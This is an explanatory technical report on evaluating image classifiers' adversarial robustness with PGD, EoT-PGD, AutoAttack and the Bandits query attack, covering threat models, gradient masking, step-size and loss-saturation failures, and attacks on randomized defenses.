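# Testing adversarial robustness with PGD, EoT-PGD, AutoAttack and the Bandits query attack

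## What does an adversarial attack measure about a classifier?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Its accuracy is the share of test pictures it labels correctly. Its adversarial robustness is how well it keeps labeling pictures correctly when someone slightly alters them to cause mistakes. A network can be highly accurate but have no adversarial robustness. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes an ordinarily trained network that correctly labels 94.78% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. When an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, which people often cannot see, the network's accuracy falls to 0%. The paper also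 notes that after a decade of work on the problem, networks are still far less robust than human vision.

Researchers usually can't calculate a network's exact robustness in practice, so they estimate it by attacking the network. An attack searches for changes to an image that make the network misclassify it, and researchers count the images for which it succeeds. This report covers projected gradient descent (PGD); EoT-PGD, a version of PGD for models with a random component; AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks; and Bandits, which needs only the model's outputs.

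### Adversarial examples and threat models

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack, give a definition that serves for all four. Let the classifier g take an image x made of d pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and return K numbers g₁(x), …, g_K(x), one per class. The predicted label is the class with the largest number. Suppose that x belongs to class c and that g labels it correctly. An input z is then an adversarial example for g at x if

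argmaxₖ gₖ(z) ≠ c,  D(x, z) ≤ ε,  and z ∈ [0, 1]^d.

The first condition requires the model to misclassify z. The second keeps z within a distance ε, the attacker's budget, of the original. The third keeps z a valid image, so a pixel value of 0.98 can rise by at most 0.02, whatever the budget. The definition assumes that a change this small never alters the true class, without referring to what a person would see. D and ε must be chosen to make this assumption reasonable.

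The budget is one part of a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to disprove or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. An attack therefore refutes a defense's claim only if it stays within the limits of the defense's stated threat model, though adversarial examples outside those limits may still be interesting.

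Two distances D matter here, the l-infinity norm and the l2 norm. Suppose an attack changes a three-pixel image from x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.90) to z = (0.53, 0.16, 0.90), a change of (0.03, −0.04, 0). The l-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any one pixel value, here 0.04. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. Changing only the first pixel, by 0.05, gives the same l2 norm but raises the l-infinity norm to 0.05, so an l-infinity budget of 0.04 allows the first change but not the second. The two norms can differ much more in large images. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colors, or 3,072 values, and changing every value by ε gives an l-infinity norm of ε but an l2 norm of √3072 · ε, about 55ε. An l-infinity budget therefore allows faint noise across the whole image, while an l2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the entire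 change in a few pixels.

Neither norm tracks human perception well. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out that shifting a picture by one pixel is invisible to a viewer but produces a large l2 distance. Carlini and colleagues concede that the threat model is narrow, but defend it on the grounds that a model that fails inside such a small, well-defined region will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. However, robustness within an l-infinity or l2 budget does not imply robustness to anything else.

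### What the attacker computes, and from what

The numbers g₁(x), …, g_K(x) are called logits. The network turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, pₖ = exp(gₖ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ). The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_c, where c is the correct class. It is small when the model gives that class a high probability. For example, if three classes have logits (2.0, 1.0, 0.1) and the first class is correct, p_c is 0.66 and the loss is 0.42. If an attacker's change moves the logits to (1.2, 1.5, 0.1), p_c falls to 0.37, the loss rises to 0.99, and the predicted label changes to the second class.

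Most attacks therefore look for the allowed z with the highest loss. However, a higher loss does not guarantee misclassification. At logits (1.0, 0.9, 0.9), the loss is 1.03, higher than in the successful case just given, but the model still returns the right label. An attack that maximizes the loss can thus miss an input that the model misclassifies.

To increase the loss, an attacker uses the input gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels rather than the network's weights, as in training. The weights stay fixed. Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value rises. If the entries for the three-pixel image were (2, −5, 0.5), raising the first and third values by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.01 would add about 0.075 to the loss. This estimate holds only close to x, because the loss surface bends further away. Mucsányi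 and colleagues stress that the surface is not convex, so following gradients is not guaranteed to reach the highest loss within the budget.

Whether the attacker can compute this gradient depends on their access to the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) makes one exception. If a defense draws random numbers when it classifies, the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn. Carlini and colleagues justify granting the attacker this much knowledge by citing Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a defender must not rely on the method staying secret.

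A score-based black-box attacker can only query the classifier. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018), which introduced Bandits, models this access as an oracle that takes an input and returns the value of the loss, without a gradient. Each submitted input counts as one query. An attacker can compute the loss from the logits or probabilities, but needs a different kind of attack if the classifier returns only the winning label. Since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, resistance to white-box attack is in principle the stronger finding. Black-box attacks are still useful because many real systems offer only query access, and because these attacks don't depend on gradients, which may be misleading.

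### Why the measured number is an upper bound

The quantity one would like to know is the share of test inputs for which no adversarial example exists. Call this the true robust accuracy. For n test inputs it is

(1/n) Σᵢ min over allowed z near xᵢ of [g labels z correctly],

where the bracket is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is not. An input that the model gets wrong before any attack scores 0 from the start. The minimum runs over every allowed z, and there are far too many to try. With a budget of 8/255 and whole-number pixel values, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 settings, and the number of candidates has about 3,780 digits. An attack tries some hundreds or thousands of them. A minimum over fewer points can never be lower than the minimum over all of them, so the robust accuracy that an attack produces, the share of inputs still classified correctly after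 it, is an upper bound on the true value.

A successful attack proves that the model can be fooled, and anyone can check this by running the model on the adversarial example. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because it could mean that the model is strong or that the attack is weak, and the result alone doesn't show which. Athalye and colleagues conclude that a defender has to show that no attack can work, since one working attack is enough to show that the defense can be bypassed.

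The bound can be far above the true robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, describes a CIFAR-10 defense whose makers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered the figure for the same model to 18.50%. The benchmark's maintainers then ran Square Attack, a random search that is one of AutoAttack's four attacks, with 30 restarts (fresh runs from other starting points) instead of one, and the figure fell to 7.40%. Most gaps are much smaller. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a reduced AutoAttack, with one attack left out and 40 steps instead of 100, and, as expected with a weaker test, got accuracies about 0.5% above those on the leaderboard.

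A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy by showing that no adversarial example exists for certain inputs. For one model tested on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein report a proven lower bound of 93.32% and an upper bound of 93.96% from AutoAttack. The true robust accuracy lies within that 0.64-point gap. Bounds this close are rare because the proof techniques mostly work on networks designed for them.

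### One success is enough

If one adversarial example is enough to show that an input is not robust, then an input counts as robust only when every attack on it fails. Suppose a model classifies five inputs correctly, and we run two attacks, A and B, on each.

| Input | Attack A | Attack B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | succeeds | fails | broken |
| 2 | succeeds | fails | broken |
| 3 | fails | succeeds | broken |
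| 4 | fails | fails | robust so far |
| 5 | fails | fails | robust so far |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 80% | 40% |

B is a much weaker attack than A, but it still lowers the combined figure because it succeeds on some inputs where A fails. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting this combined figure, which takes the worst outcome for each input and then averages over inputs. Averaging for each attack and quoting the lowest average would give 60% here and overstate the model's robustness.

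On one of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested, the four attacks in AutoAttack gave robust accuracies of 69.62%, 29.73%, 29.10% and 66.77% when run separately, and 26.93% together. On a test set of 10,000 images, 217 images withstood the strongest single attack but not at least one of the others. Adding an attack can only lower the upper bound on robust accuracy or leave it unchanged. The bound may still be above the true value, because all the attacks may miss the same adversarial examples.

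### Gradient masking and adversarial training

The best-known reason an attack can miss existing adversarial examples is gradient masking, which means that the model's gradients are useless for finding them. Masking can be unintentional. For instance, multiplying all logits by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged but can make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves a gradient-based attack without a usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients when masking results from how a defense is built, whether through operations without a usable derivative, randomness, or computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They examined nine defenses accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. With attacks designed to get around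 the effect, they circumvented six of these defenses completely and one partially.

Adversarial training is the main defense that held up in that study. Instead of fitting the weights θ to the training images as they are, it fits them to the worst versions within the budget:

minimize over θ the average of  max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, c; θ).

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. In practice, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of images and trains on the resulting adversarial images. Mucsányi and colleagues calculate that training with T attack steps takes T + 1 forward and backward passes per batch instead of one. Accuracy on unaltered images also tends to drop. Adversarial training provides real but partial robustness. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the best-known adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from 87.14% to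 44.04%, below the 47.04% its developers had reported under attack, whereas four of the defenses with obfuscated gradients fell to 0%. Training against one norm also gives only limited protection against attacks under another.

Each of the four attacks addresses a particular way in which an earlier attack could fail and make the model look more robust than it is. In the table, the EoT-PGD entry follows Athalye and colleagues, the AutoAttack entry follows Croce and Hein, and the Bandits entry follows Ilyas and colleagues.

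| Attack | Access needed | What it optimizes | Weakness it was built to overcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | White-box | The loss, by repeated gradient steps within the budget | Single-step attacks stop before they reach even a local maximum of the loss |
| EoT-PGD | White-box, with the distribution of the defense's randomness but not the draw | The expected loss, with gradients averaged over many draws | One gradient from a randomized defense is a poor guide to the next run |
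| AutoAttack | White-box for three members, scores only for the fourth | Two different losses by gradient; the size of the change; a loss by random search | PGD's fixed step size, its reliance on cross-entropy, and evaluation with one hand-tuned attack |
| Bandits | Score-based black-box | The loss, along a gradient estimated from queries and prior knowledge of what gradients look like | Earlier black-box attacks needed too many queries |

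## How does PGD search for an adversarial example, and why does it sometimes fail?

PGD starts at or near the original image, takes a short step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, moves the result back inside the budget if the step went too far, and repeats. PGD takes this step from an older attack, which used it only once.

### The steepest step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced that older attack as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It moves every pixel value by the whole budget, up where the derivative of the loss is positive and down where it is negative:

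z = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, c)).

Here ∇ₓL is the input gradient, and sign replaces each of its entries with +1, −1 or 0. A pixel with a tiny derivative moves as far as one with a huge derivative because the l-infinity norm limits each pixel separately. If v is the gradient and δ is the change to the image, the loss close to x rises by about v·δ = v₁δ₁ + … + v_dδ_d. An l-infinity limit of α lets each δᵢ take any value between −α and α, so every term is largest at δᵢ = α · sign(vᵢ), and the sum is then α(|v₁| + … + |v_d|).

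An l2 limit bounds the combined size of all the pixel changes, so the loss rises most when pixels with larger derivatives change more. For a gradient v and a perturbation δ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives v·δ ≤ ‖v‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality only when δ points in the same direction as v. The steepest step of length α is therefore α · v/‖v‖₂, which raises the loss by α‖v‖₂ to first order. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists the one-step version as the "Fast Gradient L2" method.

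Suppose a classifier takes a two-pixel image, and its margin, the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, is 3x₁ − 4x₂ plus a constant. The classifier labels the image correctly as long as the margin is positive. The margin starts at 0.2, and the perturbation budget is 0.03. To lower the margin, the attacker decreases x₁, which has weight 3, and increases x₂, which has weight −4.

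- Under l-infinity, the best change is (−0.03, +0.03). The margin falls by 3 × 0.03 + 4 × 0.03 = 0.21, to −0.01, and the label flips.
- Under l2, the weights have length 5, so the best change is 0.03 × (−3, 4)/5 = (−0.018, +0.024). The margin falls by 0.054 + 0.096 = 0.15, to 0.05, and the label holds.

To flip this label, an l2 attacker needs a budget above 0.04, while an l-infinity attacker needs only about 0.029.

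The effect of the sign step grows with the number of pixels, and Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain why adversarial examples exist. If a linear model has n weights of average size m, the sign step changes its output by εmn. With 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the output changes by 0.96, although no pixel value changes by more than about 0.031. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically change the output by less than 0.02.

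For a linear model such as logistic regression, FGSM finds the most damaging change the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for FGSM to work on them too, and on a network trained on MNIST it caused errors on 89.4% of images. But a network is only roughly linear, and only close to x. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the best possible change.

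### From one step to PGD

The obvious fix is to take a small step, recompute the gradient at the new point, and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) called this the basic iterative method in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They started at the original image, changed each pixel value by 1 on the 0 to 255 scale at every step, and clipped the result to the budget. For a budget of 8, their rule gave 10 steps, two more than a pixel needs to reach the edge of the budget.

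Kurakin and colleagues compared FGSM with the iterative method on all 50,000 validation photographs in the ImageNet dataset. FGSM halved the accuracy of the Inception v3 network even at the smallest budgets, but accuracy then fell almost no further until the budget reached 32. The iterative method was the stronger attack at budgets below 48. They also ran a targeted version, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss for the correct one. It differs only in the label used in the loss and a minus sign in front of the step.

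Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the attack its present form and name. Gradient descent normally lowers a function; here it climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative. The main addition is a random starting point. Under l-infinity, one run goes as follows:

1. Add to each pixel value a random number between −ε and ε, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. Call this image z⁰.
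2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current image zᵗ.
3. Take a step of size α: y = zᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(zᵗ, c)).
4. Project y onto the allowed set to get zᵗ⁺¹.
5. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is up, or until the model misclassifies the image.

For an l2 budget, step 3 becomes y = zᵗ + α · ∇ₓL/‖∇ₓL‖₂, and PGD picks the starting point at random from the l2 ball, the set of points within l2 distance ε of x.

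Projection means moving to the nearest allowed point. For l-infinity, this happens separately for each pixel value. Anything above xᵢ + ε drops to xᵢ + ε, anything below xᵢ − ε rises to xᵢ − ε, and a final clip keeps the value between 0 and 1. Suppose x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.98), the budget ε is 0.04, and the attack has reached (0.53, 0.17, 0.99). A step of 0.02 in the directions (+, −, +) leads to (0.55, 0.15, 1.01). The first two values are outside the budget, so projection moves them to 0.54 and 0.16. The third is within the budget but exceeds the maximum pixel value, so the clip lowers it to 1.00.

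The l2 projection treats the image as a whole. If the change y − x is longer than ε, the attack shrinks it to length ε without altering its direction:

x + (y − x) · min(1, ε/‖y − x‖₂).

PGD then clips each pixel to the valid range. Clipping never moves a value further from the original, so the result stays within the budget. Under l-infinity, the result is also the nearest allowed point, but under other norms it sometimes isn't.

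Mądry and colleagues showed how much the extra steps matter by attacking networks trained on FGSM examples. The table gives the accuracy of their larger CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255 after three kinds of training.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | FGSM after a small random step | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
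| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% |

The network in the second row does better on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, arguing that FGSM produces such a narrow set of changes that the network learned to recognize them. Testing with FGSM alone would have made the network look almost perfectly robust when it had no robustness. The repeated gradient steps exposed this, since adding a random step before FGSM would not have.

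### What 100,000 random starts show

A run of PGD climbs to a local maximum of the loss, but there may be a higher one elsewhere within the budget. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points within the l-infinity budget for five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and ran each one until the loss stopped rising. They did this on a normally trained network and an adversarially trained one.

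For each image and network, the final losses lay close together, with no outliers. But two end points were typically about as far apart as two random points in the budget, and their changes to the image were nearly at right angles to each other. The loss dipped along the straight line between two end points, so they were separate peaks. This suggests that the loss has a great many peaks of almost the same height, and that it hardly matters which one an attack reaches. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks, and hence that a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks.

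They also acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could exist. If 0.003% of starting points led to a higher peak, 100,000 runs would have about a 95% chance of finding it. In high dimensions, however, a region can be wide in every direction and still fill a far smaller share of the volume. A box 99% as wide as the budget along each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values contains about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the points in the budget. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what PGD finds, but only weak evidence about the global maximum. The runs also use the same loss function and the same method of following its gradient, so a fault in either would affect all 100,000.

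PGD runs that reach similar losses can still differ in whether they change the label. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, PGD with 40 steps left 93.2% robust accuracy with one random start per image and 90.4% with 20. The additional images broken were presumably close to the decision boundary, where a small difference in loss is enough to change the label. Croce and Hein later attacked a network from the same paper with Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It left 88.56% robust accuracy, against 90.57% for a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss. Adversarial examples therefore existed where a strong gradient attack had found none, though this does not refute the conjecture, which concerned only gradient attacks.

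*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) gives another reason not to infer robustness from the loss. It compares two adversarially trained models whose average loss rose almost identically over 20 steps of PGD, although their robust accuracies differed substantially. The comparison is not exact, since the loss curves were measured with an attack budget of 0.1 and the accuracies with a budget of 0.2.

### Steps of a fixed length

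Standard PGD uses a fixed step size α, which the user must choose. If α is too small, the attack ends before it can use the whole perturbation budget. N steps can change a pixel value by at most Nα, so ten steps of 0.01 use at most a third of a budget of 0.3. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST attack, with 40 steps of 0.01, could get from the original image to the edge of that budget, but not from one edge to the opposite one, which a random start may require.

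This mistake still turns up. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which tests classifiers of tabular cybersecurity data, follows up an earlier result in which PGD was weaker than FGSM because its step was 0.01. PGD grew stronger with larger steps and overtook FGSM at 0.05 and above. The paper treats the effect as specific to normalized tabular data, but the same arithmetic applies to images. Its remedy is to set the step to the budget divided by the number of steps, which lets a run reach the edge only if it never changes direction.

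PGD can also fail because its step is too large and jumps over the adversarial examples. Suppose that the loss is highest when one pixel value has risen by 0.005, and that the model misclassifies the image only for rises between 0.002 and 0.008. With a step of 0.01 from the original image, the change in the pixel value goes to 0.01, where the derivative is negative, then back to 0, where it is positive, and keeps alternating between the two. A step of 0.005 would succeed immediately, and so would a step of 0.01 from a starting change of −0.006, which lands on 0.004. A random start is therefore also useful because it shifts the grid of points that a fixed step can reach.

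*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) found that such cycles are common on images that the attack fails to break. They occur at the edge of the budget, when the loss keeps rising toward a point outside it. Each step carries the image past the edge and the projection puts it back, so the image alternates between two points on either side of the best allowed point. Longer loops also occur, more often on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet. Plain PGD doesn't use information from earlier steps, and the gradient at a given point never changes if the model has no random component, so a run that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same loop. An attacker can therefore stop the run there and get the same result.

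No single step size avoids both problems on every model. Croce and Hein tried steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on dozens of defenses, and the best choice varied between them. On some defenses with masked gradients, the best was 2ε, which is large enough to cross the whole allowed range in one step. They suspect that PGD then works as a kind of informed random search, which suffers less from bad gradients than climbing in small steps does. Their remedy is APGD, a part of AutoAttack that shortens the step as the attack proceeds.

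On typical models, using a fixed step size seems to weaken PGD only slightly. Across 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness, Croce and Hein's best general-purpose version of fixed-step PGD, which carries over part of each step into the next, left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% on the cross-entropy loss, compared with 54.00% for APGD. Doldo and colleagues report that APGD often does no better than fixed-step PGD, or does worse. They also report that on ImageNet, fixed-step PGD usually comes within 1% of the robust accuracy that RobustBench's ensemble of attacks finds. The choice of loss matters more. When Croce and Hein kept the same fixed-step attack but replaced cross-entropy with another loss, the average fell from 54.84% to 50.42%.

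### When cross-entropy goes flat

The replacement was a loss equal to the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. To see what is wrong with cross-entropy, write it in terms of the logits g₁, …, g_K:

L = −log p_c = −g_c + log(exp(g₁) + … + exp(g_K)).

The derivative of the second term with respect to gₖ is exp(gₖ) divided by the sum of the exponentials, which is the probability pₖ. The first term contributes −1 for the correct class and nothing for the others. So

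∂L/∂g_c = p_c − 1, and ∂L/∂gₖ = pₖ for every wrong class k.

By the chain rule, the input gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual logits, with these numbers as weights:

∇ₓL = (p_c − 1)∇ₓg_c + Σ pₖ∇ₓgₖ, summed over the wrong classes.

As the model becomes more confident in the correct class, p_c approaches 1 and every other probability approaches 0. All the weights then shrink toward zero, even if changing the pixels would easily move the logits. For example, if three classes have logits (5, 3, 1) and the first is correct, multiplying all the logits by 100 raises p_c from about 0.87 to almost exactly 1.

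| | Logits (5, 3, 1) | Logits (500, 300, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.867 | 1 minus about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| Exact gradient in the logits | (−0.133, 0.117, 0.016) | (−1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷, 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷, 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴) |
| Gradient in single precision | (−0.133, 0.117, 0.016) | (0, 0, 0) |

The rescaling changes no labels, and in exact arithmetic PGD could still use the tiny gradient, since both versions of the step depend only on its direction. But single precision, the number format most networks use, cannot represent a positive number much smaller than 10⁻⁴⁵. The gradient becomes exactly zero, so its sign is also zero and PGD stays where it started, regardless of the number of steps or how the step size is chosen.

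Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 defense by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss with a budget of 0.031, dividing the model's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 before computing the loss. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was almost completely ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness. An attacker with white-box access can do this because any adversarial example for the rescaled model also fools the original.

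Their main evaluation left the logits unchanged. The model classifies 81.30% of clean test images correctly, and APGD on cross-entropy lowered this only to 79.67%, breaking 163 of 10,000 images. A targeted APGD with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits lowered it to 41.16%. An untargeted run with the same loss left 44.50%, so most of the difference comes from the loss rather than the targeting. Atzmon and colleagues had themselves reported 43.17%, so they had not mistaken the flat loss for robustness. Using cross-entropy alone would have almost doubled the model's estimated robust accuracy.

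Rounding can distort the gradient well before it vanishes. In single precision, p_c rounds to exactly 1 once the correct logit leads the next one by about 17, while the probabilities of the wrong classes stay above zero until the lead is near 100. Between these two leads, the gradient still includes the terms that raise the wrong logits but not the term that lowers the correct one. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, attribute cross-entropy attacks' overestimates of robustness to such rounding errors and to numbers too small to represent. To reduce these errors, they rescale the logits at every step according to the gap between the two largest.

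The best scale factor s balances two effects. Multiplying the logits by s multiplies the useful part of the gradient by s, but it also makes the model more confident, which shrinks that part. With two classes whose logits differ by Δ, the useful part is proportional to s/(1 + exp(sΔ)), which is greatest when the rescaled gap sΔ is about 1.28. An earlier version of the method set the gap to 1, which would turn (500, 300, 100) into (2.5, 1.5, 0.5) and restore a gradient of −0.33 for the correct class. Yu and colleagues instead derive the factor from theory, and report stronger attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than with cross-entropy or the other losses they tried.

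Rounding is probably not the whole explanation, since a higher cross-entropy loss does not guarantee a wrong label, even when the loss is calculated accurately. The weights in the gradient can also direct an attack at the wrong part of a problem. *TsallisPGD* (2026) describes this in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel and the attack adds up the cross-entropy over all of them. Pixels that the network labels with high confidence contribute almost nothing to the gradient, while pixels whose correct label already has a low probability dominate it. PGD then uses much of its budget on pixels the network already gets wrong.

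## What does EoT-PGD add when a defense is random?

PGD assumes that the gradient at a given image is the same on every run. A randomized defense may resize the image by a random amount, add noise to it or switch off random parts of the network, so the same image can produce different logits, a different gradient and sometimes a different label each time. EoT-PGD therefore averages the gradient over several runs before taking each step.

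### One gradient is a noisy guide

In each run, the defense draws random numbers r that the attacker can't know in advance, and the resulting loss is L(z, c; r). A gradient computed with one draw gives a direction that raises the loss for that draw. Part of that direction also raises the loss for other draws, and the rest is noise.

The noise can easily point a sign step in the wrong direction. Suppose one entry of the gradient has a mean of 1 over all draws, and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3. Raising this pixel value then raises the loss on average, but one draw has the right sign only with probability Φ(1/3), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The mean of k independent draws has a standard deviation of 3/√k, so its sign is right with probability Φ(√k/3).

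| Draws averaged (k) | Standard deviation | Sign is right | Right moves minus wrong moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 63% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 85% | 71% |
| 20 | 0.67 | 93% | 86% |
| 100 | 0.30 | 99.96% | 99.9% |

If the gradient had the same mean and noise at every pixel, a step based on one draw would raise the average loss by about a quarter as much as a step based on the exact mean gradient.

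### Expectation over transformation

Expectation over transformation (EoT) replaces the loss for one draw with the average loss over all of them:

maximize over allowed z: E_r[L(z, c; r)].

If the defense picks each setting r with probability q_r, this average is the sum Σ q_r L(z, c; r). The derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives, so

∇E_r[L(z, c; r)] = Σ q_r ∇L(z, c; r) = E_r[∇L(z, c; r)].

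The gradient of the expected loss is therefore the expected gradient. The same holds for continuous randomness, such as Gaussian noise, if the loss is smooth enough. The attacker can't usually compute the expectation exactly, but can estimate it from k draws:

v = (1/k) · [∇L(zᵗ, c; r₁) + … + ∇L(zᵗ, c; r_k)].

At each step, EoT-PGD makes k fresh draws, computes v, and takes the ordinary PGD step with v in place of the single gradient. With k = 1, the attack is ordinary PGD run through the random defense. N steps take Nk forward passes and Nk backward passes.

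An attacker could use the same computation for k separate PGD runs with one draw per step. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) advises against this, arguing that an iterative attack needs a stable gradient to succeed and that repeating a failed attack doesn't provide one.

### Averaging losses, probabilities or logits

Papers that use EoT average different quantities. *Improving the Behaviour of Vision Transformers with Token-consistent Stochastic Layers* (2021) averages the loss gradients, as above. *Stochastic Security* (2020) averages the logits over the draws, then takes the gradient of a single loss. Athalye and colleagues' 2018 study of obfuscated gradients wrote the objective as an average of the classifier's output probabilities.

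These objectives differ because the cross-entropy loss is not linear. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on one draw and 0.2 on another. The table's last column compares how strongly each draw's logit gap (the correct logit minus the wrong one) influences the combined gradient.

| What the attacker averages | Resulting loss | Weight of first draw : second draw |
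|---|---|---|
| Losses | 0.81 | 1 : 80 |
| Probabilities | 0.52 | 1 : 16 |
| Logits | 0.18 | 1 : 1 |

Averaging losses puts almost all the attacker's effort into the draw that the model already gets wrong, while averaging logits gives equal weight to the draw that it still gets right. The best choice depends on how the defense reaches its decision. The defense in *Stochastic Security* classifies an image by its average logits over many runs, so an attack on the average logits targets the actual decision. However, the gradient computed from average logits is slightly biased for small k, whereas the mean of k loss gradients is correct on average for any k.

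### From printed turtles to random defenses

EoT was originally developed because adversarial images often stop working when someone prints them and photographs them from another angle. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) treated changes in angle, distance, lighting and camera noise as random transformations of the image. They maximized the average log-probability of a chosen wrong class over these transformations. They also penalized the average visible difference between the altered and original images instead of setting a fixed perturbation budget.

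"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested EoT on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, applying 1,000 random transformations to each finished adversarial image. On average, the network gave the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time. The paper also tested a 3D-printed turtle with an adversarial texture, photographed from 100 viewpoints. The network labeled it a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16, and a turtle in 2. A baseball designed to be labeled an espresso got that label in 59 of 100 photographs. For the 3D objects, each step of the attack averaged over 40 simulated views. Computing new views took a lot of computation, so up to 80% of them were reused from the previous step.

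In 2018, Athalye and colleagues applied the same average to defenses that supply their own randomness. One was stochastic activation pruning, which sets randomly chosen activations in each layer to zero, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the rest. Its developers had tested it only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradients from 10 draws at each of many steps, and fixed a numerical problem in which division by numbers close to zero made the gradients explode. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at an l-infinity budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. The derivation above doesn't strictly apply to this attack, because the image influences which activations the defense drops and averaging the gradients ignores that influence, but the attack still worked.

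The other was random resizing and padding, by Xie and colleagues. It enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame of zeros, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Xie and colleagues' strongest attack optimized an image against a small, fixed set of these combinations, and the model kept 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet images it had originally classified correctly. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to its fixed set. An attack can estimate the average over all 12,528 combinations from a random sample, although Xie and colleagues had dismissed an attack on many more combinations as "computationally impossible". With fresh draws at each step, EoT reduced accuracy to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031, and the model gave every image the wrong label that the attacker had chosen for it.

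### What counts as a success

The usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that the classifier always gives the same label for the same image. If a random classifier mislabels an image on only 30% of runs, whether the attack has succeeded depends on the rule for counting success. The table shows the probability of success under four such rules for an image that the model misclassifies on 30% or 90% of runs.

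| Rule for success | 30% of runs wrong | 90% of runs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on one run | 30% | 90% |
| Wrong at least once in 10 runs | 97.2% | almost 100% |
| Wrong on more than half of 10 runs | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Wrong on all 10 runs | 0.0006% | 34.9% |

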